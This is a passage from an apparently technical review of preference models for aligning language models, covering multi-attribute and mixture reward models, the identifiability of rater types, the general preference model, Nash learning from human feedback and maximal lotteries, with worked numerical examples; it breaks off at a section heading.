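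In a vector model, each rater instead multiplies a response's score on each attribute by a personal weight and adds up the results. More of an attribute is then always better or always worse for a given rater, whereas an ideal point allows for too much of a good thing. The models are closely related. If a rater's dissatisfaction is the squared distance from an ideal length, the rater's score for a response is

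−(length − ideal)² = 2 · ideal · length − length² − ideal²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels out of comparisons. The remaining terms form a vector model with two attributes, length and length squared.

The chatbot user who has just lost their job shows how personal weights can produce a cycle. Suppose the three responses score as follows:

| Response | Information | Comfort | Planning |
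|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose a third of raters care only about information, a third only about comfort, and a third only about planning. Response A beats response B on information and planning, so two-thirds of raters prefer A to B. Two-thirds also prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

Multi-attribute reward models produce scores like those in the table. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, note that these models often need ratings of each attribute, which cost more than simple comparisons, and that developers must choose the attributes before collecting the data.

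Several attribute scores become a single score when a developer combines them with fixed weights. With equal weights, A, B and C all score 2. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they score 2.2, 2.1 and 1.7. No fixed weights can reproduce the cycle, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about linear combinations in general. Weights that depend on the prompt can't reproduce it either, because all three responses answer the same prompt. The weights would have to change with the rater or with the pair. Separate attribute scores are still useful to a developer who wants to change the weights later without collecting new data.

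### Random effects, distributions and types

In a random-effects model, rater h's score for response i is sᵢ + bₕᵢ, where sᵢ is the population's average score and bₕᵢ is the rater's lasting deviation from it. Random noise, drawn anew for each comparison, also affects the rater's choice. Ulf Böckenholt and other psychometricians extended Thurstone's model in this way, usually with normal distributions. Researchers need several comparisons from each rater to distinguish a lasting deviation from noise.

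Like other models with normally distributed impressions, these can describe differences between raters but can't produce cyclic majorities. In 2006, Rung-Ching Tsai and Böckenholt extended the random-effects approach to intransitive preferences. A model can represent a single rater's cycle by adding lasting deviations for particular pairs as well as for particular responses.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes MixDPO, a method from Imai and colleagues that applies a similar idea to language models. MixDPO averages the choice probabilities over a population of raters who differ in sensitivity, meaning how sharply they respond to a given gap in scores. If every sensitivity is positive, the average probability still rises with the gap, so the model has one score per response with a different link function. It can describe a population in which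 some raters are more decisive than others, but not one in which raters have opposite preferences.

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who introduced the idea of hidden context, proposed predicting a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the choice probabilities follow Thurstone's Case III. Developers can treat a large standard deviation as a sign that raters may disagree about the response. This version can't produce cyclic majorities, but distributions of other shapes can, as the fund manager's three portfolios did. Separate distributions don't show whether the raters who like one response are the ones who dislike another.

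A mixture model keeps track of this by giving each type of rater a full set of scores. Chidambaram and colleagues' version trains one policy per type in a repeating cycle:

1. From each annotator's choices, estimate the probability that the annotator belongs to each type.
2. Retrain each type's policy on all the data, giving each annotator's choices a weight equal to that probability.
3. Update the estimated size of each type and start again.

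The procedure can stop at a poor solution, so the result depends on the starting guess. Fang and colleagues call Bradley-Terry mixtures notoriously difficult to analyze, and much recent research studies when data can determine the types at all.

### Why anonymous pairs can't reveal types

Suppose half the raters like long responses and the other half like short ones equally strongly. Overall, they would split 50-50 on every pair of responses, and so would raters with no preference about length. Chidambaram and colleagues use two opposite types of rater like these to prove that one comparison from each rater can't identify the distribution of preferences, even with infinitely many raters.

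*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies the same ambiguity. When raters must choose, their disagreement could reflect lasting differences between them, judgments the forced choice hides (such as "neither is better"), or both.

Asking each rater to pick the best of three responses can separate the two populations. Suppose the responses score 0, 1 and 2 for length. A rater who likes length adds these scores to their utility, one who dislikes it subtracts them, and both follow Luce's rule. The choices are then:

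| Population | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes length | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Dislikes length | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Half of each | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| No preference | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The divided population chooses the medium response less often because it is nobody's most likely choice. If the raters' tastes were twice as strong, the medium response's share would fall to 12%. Paired comparisons can't show this because the two types' choices exactly mirror each other.

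The general theorem comes from a 2012 paper by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to language models. The theorem assumes that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that choices follow Luce's rule. With unlimited raters, a single choice by each rater from at least three options is then enough to determine the whole distribution of weights. The theorem also requires that the features vary enough, that the responses raters see don't depend on their weights, and that extreme weights aren't too common.

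For identification, raters only have to pick a favorite from three or more responses. Pairs also work if the developer knows which rater made each choice and has enough choices from each. Raheja and Pochhi, who credit the result to Qin and colleagues, are therefore too strict in writing that identification requires rankings of three or more responses. For pairs, Chidambaram and colleagues show that a developer can recover a rater's weights from choice probabilities on as many suitably varied pairs as there are features. But a realistic reward model has so many features that few raters would make enough comparisons.

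They tested the difference with simulated users who had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice. The table shows how accurately the best policy for each personality predicted that personality's preferences.

| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| Types learned from pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
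| Types learned from choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Types known in advance | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choices among three responses improved the results for the opposite personalities, but those results were still far worse than with known types. Part of the gain may have come from the extra information in each choice, since picking one of three responses means preferring it to two others.

With human raters, context effects could distort the estimates. In the length example, a compromise effect would draw raters to the medium-length response and make a divided population look more united.

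*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that a single policy for a mixed population should maximize the average reward across types of user. That average can't be inferred from anonymous choices. Even minimal information about the annotators improves the policy, and full feedback from every type of user makes it possible to learn the best one.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

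The models so far explain cycles by describing the raters. A developer can also model the choice probabilities directly, without explaining what produces them.

Let s(A, B) be the log odds that raters prefer A to B. The probabilities for A over B and B over A add up to 1, so s(B, A) = −s(A, B). A table of log odds for every pair is therefore a skew-symmetric matrix, which means that its diagonal entries are zero and each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal.

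Any matrix of this kind is the sum of a ranking part and a cyclic part. The average of each row, including the zero on the diagonal, serves as a score, and the ranking part for each pair is the difference between their scores. The cyclic part is the remainder, and each of its rows sums to zero.

In the population whose majorities cycle, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 65% and C beats A 75%. The row averages are −0.30 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.16 for C.

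| Comparison | Log odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.44 | 0.64 |
| B over C | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| C over A | 1.10 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

By itself, the cyclic part would give each response a 65% chance of beating the next one in the cycle. The ranking part puts C just above B, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit gave them equal scores. The results differ because the Bradley-Terry fit matches win rates, while the row averages match log odds.

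The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the square of the whole. The cyclic part makes up 75% of the squared log odds here, compared with 4.2% in the Chatbot Arena votes analyzed in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*.

With nine responses, the cyclic part has 28 free numbers, while the ranking part has eight. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*, develop methods for estimating both parts and identifying the cycles. Cycles among three responses are enough to build any cyclic part, but nine responses contain 84 such triads, so many combinations produce the same cyclic part. In later work, Singh and Davidov look for the combination with the fewest triads, which is usually unique.

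The later paper, *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026), gives tests for whether there is a cyclic part. The tests are mainly for comparisons that record a margin, such as the points difference in a basketball game, and Singh and Davidov found persistent cycles among teams in the National Basketball Association. Each test finds the best-fitting scores, then adds up the squared differences between the average margins and the gaps between those scores. Like any test for cycles, these need data on all three pairs in a triad.

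Cycles can also be too rare to detect. With a fixed number of comparisons per pair, Singh and Davidov's test for large sets of options requires the average squared cyclic part per pair to shrink no faster than 1/n as the number of options, n, grows. A single cycle among three options doesn't meet this condition, because the average shrinks faster than that as other options are added.

The split also depends on which options are present. If the three responses form a pure cycle in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time, their ranking scores are equal. Adding a copy of C then raises B's score and lowers A's, for the same reason that copies change Borda scores.

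### The general preference model

Estimating a separate log odds for every pair would not help with new responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a general preference model, in which a network converts each response into a vector, or list of numbers, and a fixed formula combines two vectors into a log odds. With two numbers per response, (a, b), the formula is

s(i, j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the predictions can't depend on the order of presentation. If b is always 1, the formula becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a as the score. Longer vectors consist of several such pairs of numbers, and the model adds up their contributions. The network can also weight each contribution differently for different prompts.

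The formula has a simple geometric meaning. If we draw each vector as an arrow from the origin, with length L and angle θ measured counterclockwise, then

s(i, j) = LᵢLⱼ · sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Raters therefore tend to prefer i to j if the shorter turn from i's arrow to j's is counterclockwise. Suppose A, B and C have arrows of equal length L at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Then A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, each with log odds of L² · sin 120°, or 0.866L². If L² is 0.80, the log odds are 0.69 and each win probability is two-thirds.

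These are the same probabilities as in the job-loss example, where three types of rater had different priorities. One person with cyclic preferences and some noise could also produce them. The general preference model represents the cycle equally well in either case, so it gives no information about the cause.

The statistician John Gower used this geometry in 1977, before reward models existed. He represented skew-symmetric tables as points in a plane, where the area of the triangle formed by two points and the origin shows the size of the table entry for that pair. The two-number formula gives twice that area, with a sign for the direction.

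*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that sufficiently long vectors can reproduce any skew-symmetric matrix, and therefore any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A model that takes both responses as input together can do this too, but it has to process every pair separately, and its output can change with the order of the responses. For 64 responses, it has to run the network at least 2,016 times, while the general preference model runs it 64 times, once for each response, and then does simple arithmetic.

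### A cycle with a clear winner

Suppose a fourth response, D, is better than A, B and C, which still form a cycle. The two-number model can't represent this. The vectors for A, B and C in the example point evenly around a circle, so they add up to zero. Because the formula is linear, D's log odds against the three must also add up to zero, whatever D's vector is, so D can't beat all of them.

Huang and colleagues prove that a two-number model cannot represent a response, D, that beats every response in a cycle. D can beat only responses whose arrows lie within the half-circle counterclockwise from its own, and no cycle fits inside a half-circle. With four numbers, the model can use one pair to represent the cycle and the other to rank D above it.

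They also claim that for any fixed vector length, some cycle makes it impossible to add a response D that beats all its members. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it fixes the cycle's vectors in advance and repeats the same circle in every pair of numbers. A single larger circle in one pair would give the same choice probabilities and leave the other numbers free to represent D.

The claim is still true if the model must match the choice probabilities exactly. For example, if each response has a vector of four numbers, five responses can have purely cyclic log odds that shorter vectors can't represent. Their vectors must then add up to zero, so no other response can beat all five. If the model only has to predict which response wins each step of the cycle, four numbers are enough for a cycle of any length, as Huang and colleagues' own construction shows.

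Their solution, the hybrid reward-cyclic model, gives each response a score r as well as a vector v:

s(i, j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + cyclic(vᵢ, vⱼ)

The cyclic term uses the general preference model's formula. All the vectors have length 1 before the prompt-dependent weights apply, which limits the term's size for any given prompt. In the three-arrow example, no cyclic term can exceed 0.80 if D's arrow is the same length as the others. If D's score is 2 points higher than the others' scores, its log odds against each of them are therefore at least 1.2, and it wins at least 77% of the time. Huang and colleagues also limit the size of r, so the score can override a cycle only if that limit is high enough.

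The hybrid is a general preference model with longer vectors, in which one number is the score and another is a constant. A large enough general preference model can represent anything the hybrid can, but the hybrid makes a ranking easier to learn. Huang and colleagues tested this on artificial preferences built from UltraFeedback, with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all. The models first learned which response was best, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then began to learn the cycle. The hybrid completed the first stage faster than a four-number general preference model and ended with higher accuracy. The two-number model failed to learn the cycle, as the theory predicts.

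The score r does not necessarily capture all of the ranking in the preferences. The cyclic term is purely cyclic if the vectors average zero across responses, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the cyclic term contained some of the ranking. A developer who wanted to read r as overall quality would first have to add each response's average cyclic term against the others to its r.

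### What the extra numbers cost

More flexible models have more parameters to estimate. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the general preference model that starts from known features of each response and allows other link functions. With 100 features, a linear reward has 100 parameters. An unrestricted skew-symmetric matrix has 4,950, or about 200 if it is restricted to the equivalent of two numbers per response.

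For one learning method, the upper limit on total loss during training grows with the fourth power of the number of features. Another method's limit depends less on the number of features when the features are well spread out, but it grows faster with the number of comparisons. These are worst-case guarantees, so actual losses could be much smaller.

Getting the right kind of data may be harder than getting enough of it. A general preference model trained on one pair of responses per prompt can still predict cycles, but those cycles come from how the network generalizes across prompts. Learning about types of rater requires choices among three or more responses, or many comparisons from each identified rater.

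Some of these models also give the developer no single number to maximize. With separate rewards for several types, the developer can train a policy for each type, but training one policy for everyone requires deciding how to balance their interests. Averaging the rewards with fixed weights produces a single reward again. Chidambaram and colleagues instead try to minimize the largest loss that any type suffers compared with its own best policy.

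When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response, even for one rater. In the three-arrow example, every response beats one rival and loses to another, so best-of-N sampling has no winner to pick. A developer could instead maximize a response's average chance of winning against a fixed set of rivals. This average is a Borda score, which depends on the choice of rivals and no longer represents the cycle.

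## Nash-based methods: choosing a policy without a reward

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) looks for a policy that no other policy can beat, instead of relying on a fixed set of rivals.

### The preference game

Two players each choose a policy. Both policies write a response to the same prompt, and a rater picks one. The first player's payoff is the probability that the rater prefers its response, and the second player gets the rest, so one player's gain is the other's loss. For policies π and π′, the first player's payoff is

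P(π≻π′) = average of P(y≻y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

Two identical responses count as a 50-50 tie. Because raters can't judge every pair during training, the developer first trains a model that takes both responses as input and predicts P(y≻y′). The general preference model is one such model.

Munos and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst-case result against any rival. If both players use this policy, neither can do better by switching, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

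Such a policy exists and wins at least half the time against any rival. A player who sees the rival's policy before choosing can always get at least 50% by copying it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that in a game like this, a player who has to choose first can also guarantee 50%, as long as the rival sees only the probabilities and not the response drawn. No policy can guarantee more, because the rival could copy it.

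### The equilibrium of the population with cyclic majorities

In the population whose majorities cycle, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 65% and C beats A 75%. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the equilibrium policy produces A, B and C.

Against a rival that always writes A, the policy scores 5 points below 50% when it writes B and 25 points above when it writes C. These cancel out if it writes B five times as often as C. Against a rival that always writes B, writing A gains 5 points and writing C loses 15, so the policy must write A three times as often as C. The equilibrium policy therefore writes A 1/3 of the time, B 5/9 and C 1/9. Each response's share is proportional to how far the majority between the other two exceeds 50%.

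The Bradley-Terry fit gives B and C the same score and A a lower one, so a policy that maximizes this score never produces A. The table compares the equilibrium with some simpler policies.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 55% | 25% |
| Always B | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Always C | 75% | 35% | 50% |
| B 8/9, C 1/9 | 48% | 48% | 63% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% |

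A gets a third of the weight despite its low average because it is the only response that beats B. C beats A easily but gets little weight because B beats it.

The equilibrium improves the worst-case win rate only modestly, from 45% for always writing B to 50%. Against a rival that writes the three responses equally often, the equilibrium still wins 50% of the time, but always writing B wins 53%.

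### When one response beats every other

Suppose a majority prefers response D to each of the others. A policy that sometimes writes something else loses to one that always writes D, because it ties when it writes D and wins less than half the time when it doesn't. The only equilibrium is therefore to always write D, even if every majority is just 51%. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove the converse. If there are no exact ties, an equilibrium policy writes a single response only when a majority prefers that response to each of the others.

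In the earlier example where A beat both rivals but the Bradley-Terry fit ranked B first, the equilibrium policy produces only A. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the highest-scoring response beats all the others, so the equilibrium policy and an unpenalized reward maximizer produce the same response.

If no response beats every other, the equilibrium puts weight only on responses in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it, though it may leave some members out. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium divides its weight equally among three of them, so the policy never produces the fourth.

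The payoff doesn't have to be the win probability. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, work out which other functions of it would do. To find a response that beats every other, the payoff must be lower for any probability below 50% than for 50% itself, and no lower for any probability above it. For a payoff that changes smoothly around 50%, staying within the Smith set also requires symmetry, so that winning 70% of the time gains as much as winning 30% of the time loses. Several payoffs meet these conditions but divide the worked population differently:

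| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probability | 33% | 56% | 11% |
| Log odds of winning | 32% | 57% | 10% |
| Which response has the majority | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The shares within a cycle therefore depend partly on the developer's choice of payoff. If the payoff is the log odds, then under the Bradley-Terry formula it equals one response's reward minus the other's. A player can't affect the rival's reward, so its best strategy is to maximize its own response's reward, as in ordinary RLHF.

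### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had already studied this solution as the maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras described it in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed the theory in the 1980s. A lottery gives each option a probability of winning the election. The margin between two options is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery has a positive average margin against it.

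*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the preference game has the same solution if an indifferent voter counts as half a vote for each option. Raters who choose at random when indifferent produce the right data automatically, but if they favor whichever response appears first, the developer has to vary the display order.

The link matters because of a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. With three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy three modest conditions at once: it respects unanimous preferences, it does not let one voter dictate the result, and its ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, concerns group decisions, unlike the condition of the same name for one person's choices.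 In 2020, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt proved that if the group ranks lotteries instead of single options, exactly one method satisfies versions of these conditions, given some technical assumptions about how people compare lotteries. That method ranks the maximal lottery first.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to name its favorite color. Two of their five simulated voters ranked red first, then green, then blue. The other three ranked blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colors 60% of the time. Red beats green 100% of the time and blue 40% of the time, so its average win rate is 70%, the highest of the three. The model trained with RLHF almost always answered red, and the one trained toward the equilibrium almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green, both models answered blue. Including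 green therefore changed the RLHF model's choice from blue to red, even though the voters' preferences between those two colors stayed the same.

Another experiment used three groups of equal size, with majority preferences that formed a cycle. The equilibrium-trained model named each color about a third of the time, while the RLHF model converged on green.

These results confirm the theory in a very easy setting. The answers were single words, the training had no KL penalty, and the equilibrium method used the voters' percentages directly from the data instead of learning to predict them. A tenth of each training batch was also an even sample of the colors, so every color kept appearing in training.

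The theorem guarantees independence only in the sense that the group's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on options that neither lottery includes. Removing an option can still change the equilibrium shares of the others. In the worked population, the equilibrium policy produces C a ninth of the time when A is available, but produces only B when A is removed, because B beats C.

Maximal lotteries also handle near-copies better than Borda scores, under which adding a copy can change the winner. In the equilibrium, a response and its copy split the probability that the response had alone.

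### Nash-MD

A computer can solve the game directly when there are few responses, but a language model can write far too many for that. The obvious alternative, repeatedly training a new policy to beat the latest one, cycles forever in the worked population. The best reply to always writing B is always writing A, the best reply to that is always writing C, and the best reply to always writing C is always writing B again.

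An old remedy, fictitious play, trains each new policy against an even mixture of all the earlier ones. The average of the policies converges to the equilibrium, but the developer has to store and run many large models. Researchers therefore look for methods in which the last policy converges without averaging.

Nash-MD, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, does this by changing the game. Each player pays a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model μ:

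P(π≻π′) − τ · KL(π, μ) + τ · KL(π′, μ)

The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty, as β does in RLHF. The penalized game has exactly one equilibrium. Nash-MD approaches it by repeating three steps with a learning rate η:

1. Build an opponent by mixing the current policy with the starting model. The opponent's probability for a response is proportional to the current policy's probability raised to the power 1 − ητ, times the starting model's probability raised to the power ητ.
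2. Calculate each response's chance of beating this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each response by e^(η × that chance), and rescale the results so they add up to 1. This is the new policy.

Suppose the starting model writes A, B and C equally often. A beats this opponent 43% of the time, while B and C each beat it 53% of the time. With η at 1, the new policy writes A 31% of the time and B and C 34% each, so the first step follows the Borda scores. But as the opponent writes A less often, C is compared less often with the response it beats most easily, and B moves ahead of C.

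Munos and colleagues prove that if η shrinks at the right rate, the KL divergence between the penalized equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). When τ is 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The bound is a worst case, and it assumes that training can set each response's probability separately and that the preference model is correct.

With a real language model, Nash-MD draws one response from the policy and one from the opponent. The reward for the policy's response is its predicted chance of beating the opponent's, minus one half and the usual KL penalty. A reinforcement learning step then makes high-reward responses more likely. A separate setting controls how much of the starting model goes into the opponent. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, it runs from 0, where the policy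 plays against itself, to 1, where it plays against a fixed opponent.

### Self-play, and play against a fixed opponent

Self-play methods use the current policy as its own opponent. SPO, the method in the color experiment, draws several responses to a prompt from the policy and gives each one a reward equal to its average chance of beating the others. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy, and the cycle repeats. The rewards are Borda scores, but the competing responses change as the policy changes, so a response that scores well early can score worse later. At the end, SPO returns an even mixture of all the policies it has produced.

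SPPO, also short for self-play preference optimization, multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its win rate against the current policy. It then trains the network toward the resulting probabilities with a squared loss. INPO adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model and trains on pairs of responses, so it doesn't need to estimate each response's win rate.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) keeps the opponent fixed. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write out its loss, which is a squared error. It is zero if, for every two responses y and y′,

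log( π(y) / π(y′) ) − log( μ(y) / μ(y′) ) = ( P(y≻ν) − P(y′≻ν) ) / τ

where ν is the opponent. IPO therefore needs no Bradley-Terry formula, but it still has a scalar reward, namely each response's win rate against ν. It can't represent a cycle for the same reason that Borda scores can't. An advantage is that a win rate always lies between 0 and 1, whereas Bradley-Terry score gaps can grow without limit. If the opponent is instead the current policy, IPO becomes a self-play method and approaches the equilibrium.

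### How the penalty moves the solution

The penalized equilibrium satisfies the same equation as IPO, except that the opponent is the equilibrium policy itself. The table shows the results for the worked population when the starting model and IPO's fixed opponent both write A, B and C equally often.

| Method | A | B | C | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, no penalty | 33% | 56% | 11% | 50.0% |
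| Equilibrium, τ = 0.01 | 30% | 57% | 13% | 50.4% |
| Equilibrium, τ = 0.1 | 22% | 49% | 29% | 53.3% |
| Equilibrium, τ = 1 | 31% | 35% | 34% | 53.6% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 16% | 42% | 42% | 55.6% |

With τ at 0.1, the policy writes C more than twice as often as it would without a penalty, and a rival that always writes B beats it 53% of the time. The policy is guaranteed to win at least 50% of the time against any rival only in the game without penalties. A starting model that strongly favored one response would move the solution further from the one without a penalty, because at this τ a response that wins 55% of the time against the policy gains only a factor of 2.7 in odds over one that wins 45%.

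Munos and colleagues defend the penalty with the same argument used in RLHF, that the learned model is more reliable near its training data. An exact equilibrium of an inaccurate preference model may be worse than an approximate one that stays close to the training data. A developer may also want to stay close to a model already known to be safe.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study a method without the penalty. They measure a policy's distance from equilibrium by its duality gap, which is twice the margin by which its best rival's win rate against it exceeds 50%. The policy with τ at 0.1 has a gap of about 0.07. Their table of guarantees, which omits logarithmic factors, includes the following methods for the same game.

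| Method | Steps to reach a gap of δ | Policy that converges |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1/δ² | Average of all policies |
| MPO | 1/δ² | Last policy |
| ONPO | 1/δ | Average of all policies |
| EGPO | 1/δ | Last policy |
| OMWU | log(1/δ) | Last policy |

Halving the gap takes four times as many steps at the first rate and twice as many at the second. With OMWU, the method the paper analyzes, it takes only a fixed number of extra steps. OMWU makes a provisional update, checks how responses would do against the provisional policy, and then uses the result to make the real update from the policy it started with. This lookahead dampens the circling that preference cycles cause.

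The fast rate begins only after an initial phase that may be long, and it requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability. The worked population meets this condition, but a language model's full range of outputs doesn't, because it includes nonsense that loses to every other response, and any equilibrium gives such nonsense zero probability.

### How often would an equilibrium policy vary its answers?

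Liu and colleagues argue that the equilibrium will usually be a mixture of responses. With three responses, they drew random shares for the six possible rankings and found cyclic majorities about 6% of the time. For a fixed number of raters who each rank every response, they found that as the number of responses grows, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 and the chance that one response beats all the others approaches 0. With three raters and n responses, the chance of such a winner falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

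These raters draw their rankings from a Luce model. A rater picks a favorite by applying Luce's rule to the responses' weights, then repeats this with the remaining responses until all are ranked. The chance that a rater ranks one response above another follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so the majorities in the whole population follow a single scale and contain no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few raters.

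A preference model that pools choices from many raters would come closer to the population's probabilities, and the equilibrium policy for those probabilities always produces the top response. The theorem also assumes that the weights stay within fixed limits as responses are added, which rules out hopelessly bad responses. The theorem is better evidence for cycles in small polls than for cycles in people's shared preferences.

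The measured rate of cycles is low for at least one AI judge. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found cycles in 1.4% of triples when PairRM, a small model that reads two responses together, compared summaries. The closest Bradley-Terry fit differed from PairRM's choice probabilities by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

### Variety without proportionality

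The shares of responses in a mixed policy need not resemble the raters' views, although Munos and colleagues present mixing as a way to respect diverse preferences. In the worked population, 25% of raters rank A first, 40% rank B first and 35% rank C first, but the equilibrium policy produces C only 11% of the time. When one response beats every other, the equilibrium shows the same preference collapse as an unpenalized reward maximizer.

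Shi and colleagues ask whether a different payoff could fix this. When the population follows the Bradley-Terry formula, they want the policy to write each response with probability proportional to e^score, so that a 55-45 split among raters produces a 55-45 split in the output. They prove that no payoff that is a smooth function of the pairwise preferences alone can make this policy the game's only equilibrium in every case. A payoff that also depends on the number of possible responses can, but nobody knows that number for a language model. An earlier method by some of the same researchers reaches the target by modifying the reward-based objective, so a reward model has the advantage on this measure.

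Randomizing can also be the wrong way to handle a contested answer. If a cycle among three medical answers comes from raters' mistakes, the policy will give different users different advice for no good reason. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply with the example of a request to summarize the French Revolution. There may be no summary that beats all the others, but every summary in the Smith set beats every summary outside it in a majority vote, so any summary in the set would be adequate. This is persuasive for summaries, where raters can disagree about details without anyone being wrong.

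### What a win rate leaves out

In the college admissions example, the equilibrium policy's answers never mention Pell Grants, because most users slightly prefer answers that leave them out. The equilibrium depends on how many people prefer an answer but not on how much they care.

But a reward model trained on the same comparisons has the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always solve it from comparisons alone. Solving it requires other data, such as ratings of how much an answer matters to each user.

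Horwitz and colleagues object to a related kind of averaging. Suppose one response wins 50% of the time against everything the opponent writes, while another wins 90% of the time against half of it and 10% against the rest. Both average 50%, so they are equal in the game. The researchers propose replacing the average with a risk measure that gives bad outcomes more weight, which would favor the steadier response. A developer could also apply the measure across groups of raters or types of prompt, to give more weight to very bad results for a few people when most people get good ones. The paper's main theorem shows that self-play with a single policy still finds the equilibrium, so the developer doesn't have to train a separate opponent. But the data are still choice probabilities, so a user who mildly prefers an answer counts as much as one who desperately needs it.

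### Rater error and narrow majorities

The equilibrium depends heavily on which side of 50% each preference falls. Shi and colleagues count this as a strength. If one response truly beats all the others, the equilibrium is still that response even when the estimated win rates are far off, as long as each estimate falls on the correct side of 50%.

The drawback appears when the majority is wrong. If 55% of raters mistakenly prefer a fluent answer that contains errors, the equilibrium policy without a penalty produces only that answer. Context effects can have the same result. If a flawed copy of A turns an even split between A and B into a 56% majority for A, as in the earlier example, the equilibrium policy never produces B.

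The preference model can add its own errors. Shi and colleagues note that several models in use don't guarantee that the probabilities of A over B and B over A add up to 1. The equilibrium may then include responses from outside the Smith set. Averaging the predictions over both display orders would fix this.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive than a reward to small changes in the population of raters. In their example, three types of rater are almost equally common, and each has a strong preference about a different pair of responses. A tiny change in the proportions changes which response scores best, but the equilibrium still gives each response a probability close to one third.

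This isn't true in general. Suppose A's majority over B in the worked population shrinks from 55% toward 50%. The equilibrium moves toward 37.5% A and 62.5% B, with almost no C. If the majority then tips slightly toward B, B beats both rivals and takes all the weight, so A's share drops from 37.5% to zero. This jump makes little difference to win rates. If B beats A by only 50.1% to 49.9%, the old mixture still wins more than 49.9% of the time against any rival. But users would see very different answers because of a change too small for most datasets to detect.

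Ahmed and colleagues call such narrow majorities a "fragile consensus." They look for a policy that does well against the worst combination of a rival and a change in the preferences. A budget ρ limits the change, which is measured for each pair by the KL divergence between its new and old probabilities. Reducing A's 55% majority over B to a tie requires a divergence of 0.005, while doing the same to C's 75% majority over A requires 0.144, about 29 times as much. The worst-case change therefore tends to reverse narrow majorities first.

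The method is described as a four-player game, but only two of the players are policies. The third alters the preferences, and the fourth is a number that sets the penalty for exceeding the budget.

On 60 artificial cycles, each with one narrow majority and two wide ones, the ordinary equilibrium policy's worst-case score for a budget of 0.2 was about 0.032 below the best possible. A policy trained with that budget closed 96% of the gap. But a policy trained with a budget of 0.4 did worse on average than the ordinary equilibrium when the preferences could change by 0.1 or less, so a developer choosing a budget has to estimate how wrong the preference model might be.

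## Training experiments that compare scalar rewards with the alternatives

Reward models that give each response several numbers can represent preferences that a scalar reward can't, and so can Nash-based methods. Experiments can show whether either approach produces better predictions or better policies. Most comparisons change several things at once, so a gain over a scalar reward doesn't necessarily come from dropping the scalar.

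### Comparisons among scalar methods

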